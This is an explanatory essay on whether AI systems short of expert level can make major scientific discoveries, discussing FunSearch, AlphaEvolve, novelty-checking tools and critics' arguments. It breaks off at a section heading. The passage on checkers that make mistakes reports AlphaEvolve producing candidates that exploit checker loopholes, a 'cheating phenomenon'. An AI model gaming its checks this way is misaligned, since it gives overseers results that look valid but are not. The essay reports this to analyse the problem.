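# Whether AI Systems Short of Expert Level Can Make Major Scientific Discoveries

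## The question and the terms it depends on

Scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, when researchers at Stanford built DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Today's large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can do a much wider range of tasks, including reading papers, writing code and operating other software. They are called agents when they plan and act over many steps towards a goal. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that current systems are superhuman at some parts of science, such as searching large bodies of information, while people remain better at others, such as recognising which questions are important.

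Because of that mixture, forecasters argue about two questions. The first is whether an AI system that is worse than expert researchers at research overall can still make major discoveries. The second is whether AI research, meaning the work of improving AI systems, is easier or harder to automate than research in other fields.

The answers determine which changes come first. If systems below expert level can make major discoveries, medicine or materials science could change quickly while the same systems remain unable to run a laboratory or replace an accountant. If AI research is the easiest research to automate, the first large effects will occur inside AI companies, and the improved systems will reach other sciences later. If discovery in every field, including AI research, requires the full range of an expert's abilities, ordinary office work will probably change first, because a moderately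 capable system can do much more of it.

Growth economists disagree on a similar point. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add at most 0.90% to GDP over ten years, with Chad Jones, who has asked, as a thought experiment, what would follow if AI began to innovate and growth rose to perhaps 10% a year. Acemoglu excluded changes to the process of science from his estimate because he thought large advances of that sort were unlikely within the decade. Jones has since become more cautious. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, the tasks that AI is slow to improve hold back the rest, and output is only 4% above its ordinary path after 20 years.

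### Expert level, general systems and major discoveries

Expert level means performing as well as an established researcher in a field across all of that researcher's work. A model that outscores every chemist on a chemistry examination can still fall short of expert level, because examinations cover a small part of what chemists do. Forecasters describe such a system as having uneven ability, meaning that it is far better than experts at some tasks and far worse at others. Agrawal and colleagues call this the "jagged frontier", using Ethan Mollick's phrase.

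A general system can attempt most intellectual tasks. The usual example is a language model with tools. A narrow system handles one kind of problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. A narrow system falls short of expert level almost by definition, yet AlphaFold's makers won a Nobel Prize. Anyone who counts narrow systems can therefore easily argue that AI short of expert level can make major discoveries. Most of the current disagreement is about general systems.

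A major discovery is a result that specialists in the field judge important and that nobody knew before. Novelty is easier to establish than importance, which is a matter of judgement, though even novelty can take a long search of the literature to confirm. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) argues that correct new results are not especially hard to produce, since anyone can chain a few known facts together, and that what a research community finds interesting is more arbitrary than its members like to admit. Many major discoveries do not meet the standard described by Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry. He told *Nature*, in a feature that Scientific American reprinted as *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, that he looks for a discovery that is useful, has a large impact and opens the way to further understanding.

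RAND's commentary also distinguishes computational breakthroughs, in which a machine solves a very hard but well-understood problem, from new concepts such as natural selection. Someone could believe that a system below expert level can produce computational breakthroughs but doubt that it can produce new concepts.

### Three ways of falling short

"Short of expert level" can describe a system that is worse than experts on average, one that cannot do an essential stage of research, or one that can do every stage but not reliably. Writers often shift between these meanings, and whether such a system can make major discoveries depends on which one they mean. An invented system called Tern, which a university uses to look for new antibiotics, will illustrate the difference.

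Suppose Tern does everything an expert does, only worse. One in twenty of the expert's candidate molecules survives testing, against one in a thousand of Tern's. But Tern can propose ten thousand molecules in an afternoon, and about ten of those will survive. Whether this helps depends on the checker, which is whatever tests a candidate, such as a program, an experiment or a human reader. If a fast simulation can throw out the failures, Tern finds more antibiotics than the expert does. If each candidate needs a week at the bench, Tern needs a thousand weeks of bench work per success, while the expert needs twenty. Even with a fast checker, more attempts lead to major discoveries only if Tern's best are sometimes as good as an expert's, because major discoveries come from the best ideas rather than average ones.

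Now suppose that Tern matches the expert at reading, design and analysis but cannot tell which questions deserve an answer. Agrawal and colleagues give a simple model that shows what happens. They write the growth of knowledge as

Ȧ = ω · A · S, with ω = α · β · γ · δ,

where A is the existing stock of knowledge, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. The four factors of ω stand for productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. Doubling any one factor doubles the output. Setting one to zero reduces the output to zero, whatever the size of the others, and running a million copies of Tern does not help. With a person to supply the questions, however, the same system could be extremely productive. So the answer is "no" for Tern alone and "yes" for Tern with a supervisor, and the practical issue becomes how much of the supervisor's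 time each result takes.

Finally, suppose Tern can do every stage as well as an expert but often makes mistakes. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues found what looks like this pattern when they tested 57 agents. According to Scientific American's reprint, the agents completed single research tasks about 70% of the time and whole projects, from idea to written report, about 1% of the time. A chain of thirteen independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, succeeds about 1% of the time, so unreliability alone could account for both figures, though a missing stage could too. If Tern succeeds in 1% of its projects, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Somebody must then pick out the good report from about ninety-nine bad ones that may look just as convincing, and if all the copies of Tern share a blind spot, repetition will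 not remove it.

Unreliability is also the shortfall that could disappear fastest. If the success rate of each step rose from 70% to 95%, the same thirteen-step project would succeed about half the time. Downey's figures describe agents available in 2025, so they don't establish a lasting limit.

### The stages of research

Accounts of the research process differ in detail, but most include the following stages.

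| Stage | What it involves | Can a computer do it without physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding what is worth the effort | Yes, though the judgement is difficult |
| Reading | Finding and absorbing what others have done | Yes |
| Forming a hypothesis | Proposing an explanation or a solution | Yes |
| Designing a test | Working out what would confirm or refute it | Yes |
| Running the test | Carrying out the proof, computation or experiment | In mathematics and most AI research; seldom in biology or chemistry |
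| Interpreting | Working out what the result means | Yes, once the data are in digital form |
| Persuading others | Writing, presenting, answering critics | Partly: a computer can write, but people decide whom to trust |

Running tests is the only part of research that requires physical work, and only in some sciences. Mathematicians test ideas by proving them, and AI researchers usually test theirs by running programs. This is one reason to expect AI to affect those fields early.

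Robots can take over some of the physical work. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers that concluded that commercially available robots could automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols in them. That figure probably overstates what the robots can do. King observes that published protocols read more like recipes than programs. An instruction to shake a yeast culture "overnight", for example, doesn't specify whether to shake it for 12 hours or 24, or how fast. He adds that existing automated laboratories choose from experiments that people wrote in advance, and that few researchers have worked on getting machines to invent new ones.

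Many researchers expect choosing a question to be among the last stages of research that AI masters, even though it requires no equipment. It depends on research judgment, often called taste. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes several levels of AI involvement, and even at the highest level the researcher starts with an idea or a well-posed question. Agrawal and colleagues also treat human judgment as indispensable over roughly ten years, but they acknowledge that they assume this rather than demonstrate it.

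Since a major discovery is one that specialists judge important, a system that cannot win their attention may have its best results ignored for years. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a case in which reviewers accepted three of four papers that an AI system called Carl had written with varying amounts of human input. The reviewers did not know who had written them. But passing review is only the start of acceptance. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that hand-washing reduced deaths from childbed fever, and his colleagues rejected the finding.

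### Discoverer or tool

The dispute over whether AI systems can make major discoveries often gets confused with a separate dispute over how much credit they deserve. Nobody credits a microscope with discovering bacteria, and people disagree about whether an AI system deserves more credit than a microscope does.

The best-known proposed standard is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano first put forward in 2016. The challenge is to build, by 2050, an AI system that can do research autonomously and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, though the prize itself is a symbol. In a 2021 statement, Kitano set two goals for the system. It must do research at scale and with a high degree of autonomy, and it must make strategic choices about what to study and explain the value of its results to others. He imagines AI progressing from tools that carry out isolated tasks,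 to semi-autonomous systems that work out how to investigate what people choose, to systems that choose their own topics.

The standard is hard to apply. King and his colleagues built a robot called Adam to study yeast genetics. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, because it formed hypotheses, chose and ran experiments, and then revised the hypotheses. Kitano calls Adam "highly automated, but not autonomous", because people had designed the problem and the process in detail. They agree about what Adam did but disagree about whether choosing the problem is part of discovering the answer.

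King's framework grades autonomy from 0, an ordinary computing tool, to 5, a system that identifies important problems and pursues them without human intervention. The scale does not measure scientific significance, so a level 3 system, which is confined to a question that people set, might make an important discovery, while a level 5 system might produce trivial results. Elsewhere in the survey, he takes the stricter view that any break in the loop from question to revised knowledge makes the system only a tool.

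Other proposals are stricter or more lenient. *Mathematics: the Rise of the Machines* (2025) would forbid human intervention even in choosing the data and algorithm, and would require the result to be significant and meaningful to experts. Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist*, asks for historic breakthroughs made without relying on human-generated knowledge, a condition that hardly any human scientist could meet. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) would let a joint team of people and agents qualify. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) questions the comparison with human scientists, arguing that machines are most useful for discoveries that people could not easily make by hand.

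One philosophical view holds that discovery requires competence in the field, awareness of one's own limits and broad knowledge of the subject, and that AI systems lack these. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* replies with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who plainly discovered the first pulsar, although she was a second-year doctoral student and could not at first explain what she had seen. On their account, discovery depends on successfully revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. They apply this to a system that looked for rules for packing items into bins as the items arrive. A language model wrote candidate rules, a program scored them, and after about a million rounds the system had a rule that nobody had considered before. Duede and Friedman count this as a discovery by the system. They say a calculator does not make discoveries, because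 it only speeds up the solution of problems that people can in principle already solve. This distinction seems less clear than they suggest, since people could in principle have run the same search by hand.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that 950 of its agents had made a discovery in molecular biology, a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that some biologists objected angrily, and that one replied in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part. In terms of the stages above, the objection is that most of the interpreting remained to be done.

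For forecasting, the amount of expert work that each major result still requires matters more than who gets the credit. An AI system that let one biologist do the work of fifty would transform biology even if everyone considered it only a tool, whereas a fully autonomous system that produced one good result a decade would not.

### Four views

One camp holds that systems below expert level can make major discoveries, because great strength in a few tasks, or a very large number of attempts that each take few resources, can make up for weakness elsewhere. The other camp holds that major discovery draws on so many abilities at once that a system capable of it would already be at expert level in general.

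Some forecasters expect AI research to be automated first, since its experiments run on computers and its results are quick to measure. Others expect it to be no easier to automate than other work, because it too depends on research judgment and expensive experiments. A forecaster can expect early discoveries in mathematics from systems that remain mediocre AI researchers, so a view on when AI research will be automated does not determine a view on when AI will make major discoveries.

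## The case that systems below expert level can make major discoveries

Forecasters who expect major discoveries from systems below expert level often start from the claim, made by some writers on science policy, that science is a strong-link problem. In a strong-link problem, the overall result depends on the best piece of work. A photographer who takes two thousand pictures, for example, needs one good one and can delete the rest. Aircraft maintenance is a weak-link problem, where the result depends on the worst piece, because one badly fitted part can bring down the aircraft. On this view, bad work does little lasting harm to science. Astronomers once mapped canals on Mars that did not exist, and the mistake does not hold back astronomy today.

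If that is right, the quality of an AI system's average idea hardly matters. A chemist may win a Nobel Prize for one superb idea even if nine hundred others were useless, whereas an accountant who gets one tax return in ten wrong will soon lose her clients. A system that was usually wrong but occasionally brilliant could therefore make discoveries before it was reliable enough to do accounting. Google DeepMind (2023) described FunSearch, an early discovery system, in similar terms, as a way to build on only a language model's "very best ideas".

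The claim fits some kinds of science better than others. Doctors who prescribe a common drug depend on the typical quality of the trials behind it, and a poor trial can mislead them for years. This objection is weak here because the dispute is about large advances. A more serious problem is that bad ideas do little harm only when somebody can easily recognise and discard them.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

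A computer can make far more attempts than a person. Take Tern again, the imaginary antibiotic-hunting system, with one good candidate in a thousand. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system has a 0.1% chance of making a discovery on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 independent attempts. The calculation doesn't hold if every attempt is prone to the same error.

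Suppose Tern has a 1% chance per attempt on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. The average is still 0.1%.

| Tern's chance on each attempt | How it uses 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% on every problem | All on one problem | 63% |
| 1% on a tenth of problems, zero on the rest | All on one problem, chosen at random | 10% |
| 1% on a tenth of problems, zero on the rest | One on each of 1,000 problems | 63% |

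In the middle row, a thousand attempts will almost certainly solve the problem if it is among the tenth that are solvable, and otherwise they will all fail. A second thousand attempts at the same problem would barely change the chance of success. Spreading the attempts over many problems brings the chance of solving at least one back to 63%.

In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes something like the bottom row as a new way of doing mathematics. If there are twenty known techniques, Tao suggests, AI can apply all of them to a thousand problems and see which problems they solve. People would not work through a thousand problems to find the dozen easiest. Smith concedes that the problems solved this way are neither the hardest nor the most interesting, but argues that minor results add up and that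 an obscure one occasionally turns out to be essential to something larger.

That reply works when it does not matter much which problem gets solved. But a laboratory that wants a treatment for one particular disease is in the middle row.

### Knowledge of every field

Another argument is that AI systems have read more widely than any scientist. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) observes that hardly anyone is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, whereas an AI system can draw on both at once. Pushmeet Kohli runs Google DeepMind's science programme, so he is not a neutral source. If many discoveries consist of connecting two fields whose specialists never meet, a system with mediocre judgment and very wide reading might find connections that better scientists miss.

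Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on such a connection. Gerhard Frey had noticed that a counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve with properties that mathematicians believed impossible, which linked an old puzzle about whole numbers to a different area of mathematics. One of Smith's readers, who had studied number theory, suggested that AI might find connections like this, since no person can follow more than a few subfields.

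That example shows human insight, though, and it is possible to read about two fields without noticing that they are related. The AI cases that Smith collects are more modest. In one, a Google model applied theorems from geometry and measure theory to questions about algorithms, while people chose the problems and checked every proof. Cases like this support the claim that a model's wide reading helps a human researcher, but they are weaker evidence that it can make up for poor judgment when the model works alone.

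### AlphaFold

Defenders of this view can also point to AlphaFold, a very limited system that has already made a discovery possible. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and what a protein does depends on the shape its chain folds into. Finding a single shape in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohli recounts that DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold, in 2018, predicted shapes better than any rival but not accurately enough to be useful to scientists. His colleagues redesigned it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes with atomic accuracy. A public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

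The usual reply is that experts had done the hard part by framing the problem. Kohli's own account supports this. He says protein folding suited AI because it had an enormous number of possible structures to search, a clear measure of success, and a large stock of known structures from decades of laboratory work. Biologists had also set up a regular competition, CASP, to measure how accurate predictions were.

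The reply is correct, but the experts only had to frame the problem once. AlphaFold then produced predictions for almost every catalogued protein, so each prediction required very little expert work. This shows that the system itself did not need an expert's general ability, though not that the people who worked on it could have succeeded without their expertise. Few scientific problems come with decades of suitable data and an agreed measure of success.

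### FunSearch: searching for programs

Generate-and-check search is meant to get similar results from general language models. It needs a checker, but not a specially collected dataset for each problem. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the system that produced the bin-packing rules Duede and Friedman count as a discovery.

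One of its targets was the cap set problem, which concerns a grid with three positions along each dimension. A cap set is a collection of points in the grid with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. Mathematicians want to find the largest one possible. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496.

FunSearch used a language model to write short programs that would build a list of points, rather than to write the list directly. In each round, the model received a few of the best programs so far and wrote a new variation. The checker ran the new program, confirmed that no three points were on a line, and counted the points. FunSearch stored the high-scoring programs and used them in later requests. After a very large number of rounds, one program built a cap set of 512 points.

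*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to search among programs that produce a set of points rather than search for the points directly. First, many of the best mathematical objects have a regular structure that a short program can describe, while the far more numerous mediocre ones often do not, so a search among short programs skips most of the mediocre objects. Second, it makes better use of the language model, since each request to the model takes far longer than changing a single point and checking the result.

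### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can revise hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch revised ten or twenty. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with the following steps.

1. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a checker that turns any result into one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program to improve, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them into a request together with their scores.
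3. A language model proposes specific changes to the code.
4. The checker runs the changed program. It often begins with easy tests, so that poor candidates fail quickly.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its scores in a database that keeps a variety of good programs as well as the single best one, and the loop starts again.

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones. It needs only thousands of samples and does better as the underlying model improves, whereas FunSearch needed millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones. To some extent, then, designers can choose between more attempts and better ones.

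In most of the mathematical work, the evolving program searches for an answer instead of constructing one directly. It starts from the best answer so far and searches within a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. One request to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials by ordinary code, each of which takes little compute.

### What AlphaEvolve has found

The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied twice over, uses 49. AlphaEvolve produced a search program that found a method using 48 when the entries are complex numbers. According to Novikov and colleagues, this was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The checker could be exact because multiplying out the formulas shows whether they are correct. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known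 method for 13 other sizes of matrix.

Novikov and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In eleven dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size, where the previous record was 592. On a problem that Paul Erdős posed, it improved the known bound in the sixth decimal place. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and another of its programs cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

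Whether any of this counts as major is debatable. Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds, because a program can apply the method to blocks of a large matrix, then to blocks within those blocks. For an n×n matrix, the work then grows roughly as n to the power 2.79 instead of 2.81. Mathematicians have since extended the result. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that does not need complex numbers and uses 204 operations besides the 48 multiplications, but it does not claim that computers run any faster with it.

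Theorists study a related number, called ω, which is the lowest power that any method could achieve as matrices become very large. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to help design a better optimisation program and proved that ω is at most 2.371177. The bound was 2.376 in 1990 and has fallen by about 0.005 since then. The researchers say that their step is similar in size to most of the others, and they expect much larger steps to need new mathematical ideas. This is a respectable advance for a slow-moving field, but none of AlphaEvolve's results has had anything like AlphaFold's effect.

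### Can more attempts replace better ones?

As part of a study that ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, Georgiev, Tao and colleagues compared a strong language model with a weaker one that cost about a fifteenth as much per unit of text read and a thirtieth as much per unit written. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, the weaker model needed about twice as many requests. But it was so much cheaper that running it many times was the least expensive way to beat the published record, at a total cost of a few dollars. Adding some suggestions from weaker models sometimes gave better results than using the strong model alone, perhaps because it made the candidates more varied.

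On a harder problem, about geometric objects called Nikodym sets, the weaker model never reached the most elaborate constructions. This matches the middle row of the table above, where extra attempts help with problems already within a model's range and do little for the others. Novikov and colleagues also got worse results on matrix multiplication when they used only a small model, or when they removed the evolutionary loop and kept asking the model to improve the original program.

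The people running the same experiments contributed a lot to the results. On one version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve found only constructions well short of the best known when it was given no hints. Georgiev and colleagues then told it what size of construction was possible, but not how to build one, and it matched that size. A weak system searching for something new would have no such hint, because nobody would know the answer in advance. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it than when anyone else did.

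Estimates of the human effort vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The difference may be because Georgiev's team got better at using the system with practice and worked mainly on problems with an obvious score. Access to Google's own models seems to matter less, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

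Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. Someone who agrees with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that major discovery requires expert-level general ability could accept every result so far. But Georgiev and colleagues' conclusion is about a search method running on models from 2025, and they expect stronger models to help most on the problems that need more insight.

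### When the checker makes mistakes

All these successes relied on checkers that were exact or close to it. Many sciences have nothing comparable. Suppose one of Tern's thousand candidates is good, and the checker always passes a good candidate but also passes 5% of bad ones. It will pass about 50 bad candidates along with the good one. Running Tern longer does not improve that ratio. With a million candidates, the checker would pass a thousand good ones and about 50,000 bad ones.

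A better source of candidates improves the ratio of good to bad candidates that pass the checker. One in twenty of the human expert's candidates is good, so the same checker would pass only about one bad candidate for each good one. A weaker system therefore needs a more accurate checker. A second checker with the same error rate would reduce Tern's 50 bad candidates to two or three if the two checkers made unrelated mistakes.

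In practice the ratio can be worse than the error rate implies, because a search that rewards high scores also rewards candidates that exploit flaws in the checker. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly and call it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their checkers tested a condition at a limited number of points when it should have held everywhere, and AlphaEvolve produced candidates that satisfied it only at those points. In mathematics a person can usually find the loophole and repair the checker. When each test is a slow laboratory experiment, both the search and the repairs take much longer. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope.

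### Checking whether an idea is new

Most research ideas are first judged on whether they are new. Several groups have built "AI scientists", systems of agents that propose research ideas and sometimes carry them out. Most of these systems compare each idea with earlier papers and drop it if it looks too similar. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) tested seven existing novelty checks and one of their own, ClaimNov, on 1,060 research proposals.

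One part of the test used 380 disguised copies. A language model rewrote each of 95 recent papers in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring. A good check should reject these copies, because the original papers were in the collection available to it. Another part used 400 ideas that a language model had generated from papers published in 2025. None appeared in the earlier literature supplied to the checks, but human researchers later published at least part of each one, so a good check should accept them.

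| Novelty check | Disguised copies wrongly passed | New ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 0% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 0% | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 4.7% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 11.1% | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 77.6% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 100% | 0% |

Most of the existing checks either rejected far too many proposals or passed far too many. ScholarEval passed every proposal. The filter by Si and colleagues caught every copy, but it was evidently rejecting nearly everything, because it also rejected 359 of the same 380 proposals after Liu and colleagues had removed the original papers from the collection.

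The strong-link argument depends on keeping the best idea, so checks that wrongly reject new ideas weaken it especially. If Tern has a 0.1% chance of a good idea on each attempt and the check rejects 51.8% of its good ideas, its chance of keeping at least one after a thousand attempts falls from 63% to 38%. If the check rejects 96%, the chance is about 4%. These figures hold only if the checks reject major ideas at the same rate as the ordinary ones in the test, which nobody has established.

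Good novelty checks seem possible. ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims, compares each with claims in earlier papers, and has a language model use the comparison to judge whether the proposal is new. When Liu and colleagues removed the claim-by-claim comparison, wrongful rejections rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. Because real papers often build on earlier work, they also inserted one old contribution into each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these as new, while CoI-Agent accepted 76, although the difference between the two systems on the main test was not statistically significant.

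Each check consulted a fixed collection of about 20 to 400 papers. This was easier than searching the whole literature, and the study did not measure whether a check could find the relevant paper there. All the proposals concerned AI research, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote them and was the judge in nearly all the checks. Three of the existing checks lacked a suitable pass mark or final verdict, so Liu and colleagues added one. A novelty check does not test whether an idea is true or important, so every proposal that passes still needs the slower tests.

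## The case that major discovery needs expert-level general ability

If very wide reading could make up for mediocre judgment, language models should have begun making discoveries soon after absorbing the scientific literature. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist in an interview why this had not happened. Patel said the models had memorised almost everything people know but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure. By early 2025, he had heard no good answers.

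One possible answer is that discovery requires abilities besides memory, and that the models lacked them. People who give this answer disagree about which ones were missing and how much of an expert's general ability a system would need to have them.

### Two answers to Patel

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expects current ways of training and testing models to produce "yes-men on servers" rather than original scientists. Wolf had been an excellent student and was shocked to find, when he began a doctorate, that he was a mediocre researcher. He could predict an examiner's questions but could not invent anything useful that was not already in a book. He thinks language models have the same weakness, because the hardest tests reward them for answers that people already know and nothing rewards them for doubting a textbook. He contrasts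 them with Copernicus, who doubted what every scholar of his day believed, and with Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who proposed using CRISPR to edit genes when biologists had long regarded it as a bacterial immune system.

Wolf's argument only partly supports the view that discovery needs expert-level general ability. He estimates that science has one or two such upheavals a year, so nearly all experts never cause one. The trait he describes is rare among experts, and he doesn't claim that it comes with all-round excellence. He asks for a B student who questions what everyone else has missed.

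In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests that language models haven't made major discoveries because they don't think between questions. A scientist keeps thinking in the shower and remembers the result, whereas a language model stops once it has answered. Its developers also stop updating it after training, so it learns nothing from its own work. Branwen compares it to a person with amnesia and knows of no such person who has produced major new work.

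As a remedy, Branwen proposes a background loop that picks two stored facts at random and prompts a model to find a connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the best ideas go back into the store, where the loop can combine them with others. Most of the work would be wasted, because a store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs and nearly all of them are useless. Branwen guesses that such a system might cost up to twenty times as much to run as an ordinary one, and that few users would pay for it.

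Parts of this case are now out of date. Patel's premise is no longer true as he stated it, because systems built on language models have found a larger cap set and a faster way to multiply matrices. However, those were improvements on known problems, and he had asked about unexpected connections. AlphaEvolve also shows that a frozen model can contribute to new results if a database outside the model stores earlier attempts, although people still choose the problem.

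Wolf's claim that models had generated no new knowledge has held up poorly too. AlphaEvolve does not undercut his narrower claim, about upheavals, because it extended mathematics that experts already accepted. He had predicted that an AI system would soon write a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians, and said that it would not count. Fortune (2025) reports that he repeated the point in June, contrasting mastering the game of Go with inventing it. This holds AI to a much higher standard than major discovery requires, since many Nobel Prizes have gone to people who answered a question that others had asked.

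### Solving a problem and finding one

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, make a similar distinction more carefully. In what they call the easy problem, a scientist has already specified the inputs, the outputs and a way to score an answer, as biologists had done for protein folding. The work may still be extremely difficult, and is easy only in the sense that everyone knows what success would look like. The hard problem is to formulate such a problem. They describe great scientists as usually "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

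Their main example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a heated metal gave off a substance called phlogiston, yet lead gained weight when they heated it slowly. Two computer scientists, Rose and Langley, wrote a program called STAHLp that solves the puzzle from two statements:

1. Mercury consists of calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston.
2. Calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

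Together these imply that calx consists of itself plus phlogiston plus the gas, which is impossible. STAHLp then looks for the correction that disturbs the fewest other beliefs. It adds the gas to the first statement, so that mercury and the gas together produce calx. The gas is oxygen, and the program has inferred that metals absorb it when heated.

Antoine Lavoisier started with a large, contradictory collection of reports about how substances looked, smelled and weighed, rather than with two such statements. Chemists in continental Europe did not think air could take part in a reaction and rarely measured it, so their totals seldom balanced. A program could have taken the last step, but only after Lavoisier had decided that air belonged in chemistry, that the weights before and after a reaction must match, and that "air" was really several gases.

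Battleday and Gershman add that ordinary science has the same structure, as first-year graduate students learn when they look for a topic. Researchers also keep returning to the hard problem, because they often find halfway through that they have been solving the wrong problem. Even when the goal is well known, such as curing a particular cancer, somebody has to turn it into a series of questions that an experiment can settle. This answers the objection that the most valuable problems have already been identified.

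The oxygen example is convincing about STAHLp, whose developers had done most of the discovery before running it. It is less convincing about language models, which start from the same disorderly literature a scientist reads and can propose a question in plain English. They may choose poor questions, but nobody has to write a scoring rule for them first. So far, though, AI's record in science fits the division fairly well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the clearest breakthroughs have clustered in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology and materials science.

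### What agents do not learn from papers

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this argument to current agents. They exempt mathematics, where a proof assistant can report an error within seconds. In the natural sciences, they see several obstacles that larger models will not remove, and use the search for solid materials that could carry charge inside a battery as an example.

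An agent can search for the most conductive material, but people decide before starting it whether batteries are limited by conductivity or by manufacturing. Published papers also leave out much of what laboratory researchers know, such as which recipes fail and which materials several groups have quietly abandoned. Companies train models towards the answers that human raters prefer, which favours conventional ideas. Agents are also poor at revising their beliefs. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs, which found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26% of cases.

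They tested the point about conventional ideas by giving 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asking each model for ten new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They then measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the materials papers, two answers from the same model scored 0.72 on average, and answers from different companies' models scored 0.64. They also measured how many distinct ideas a set contained after discounting near-duplicates. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

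This weakens the argument that only the best attempt counts, since a thousand attempts will contain far fewer than a thousand different ideas. But Bisht and colleagues compared the models only with each other, and ten biologists who had just read the same paper might also suggest much the same next step.

Some of the other evidence that Bisht and colleagues cite suggests that the gaps are specific and possibly temporary. In one study, chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failures, and it chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did, even though it lacked nearly every other ability a chemist has. Bisht and colleagues also propose specific remedies: records of failed experiments, simulators that models can train against, and a lasting record of what an agent believes and how strongly. Someone who expects discoveries from systems below expert level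 could accept the whole diagnosis and expect engineers to act on it.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on whether abilities come together

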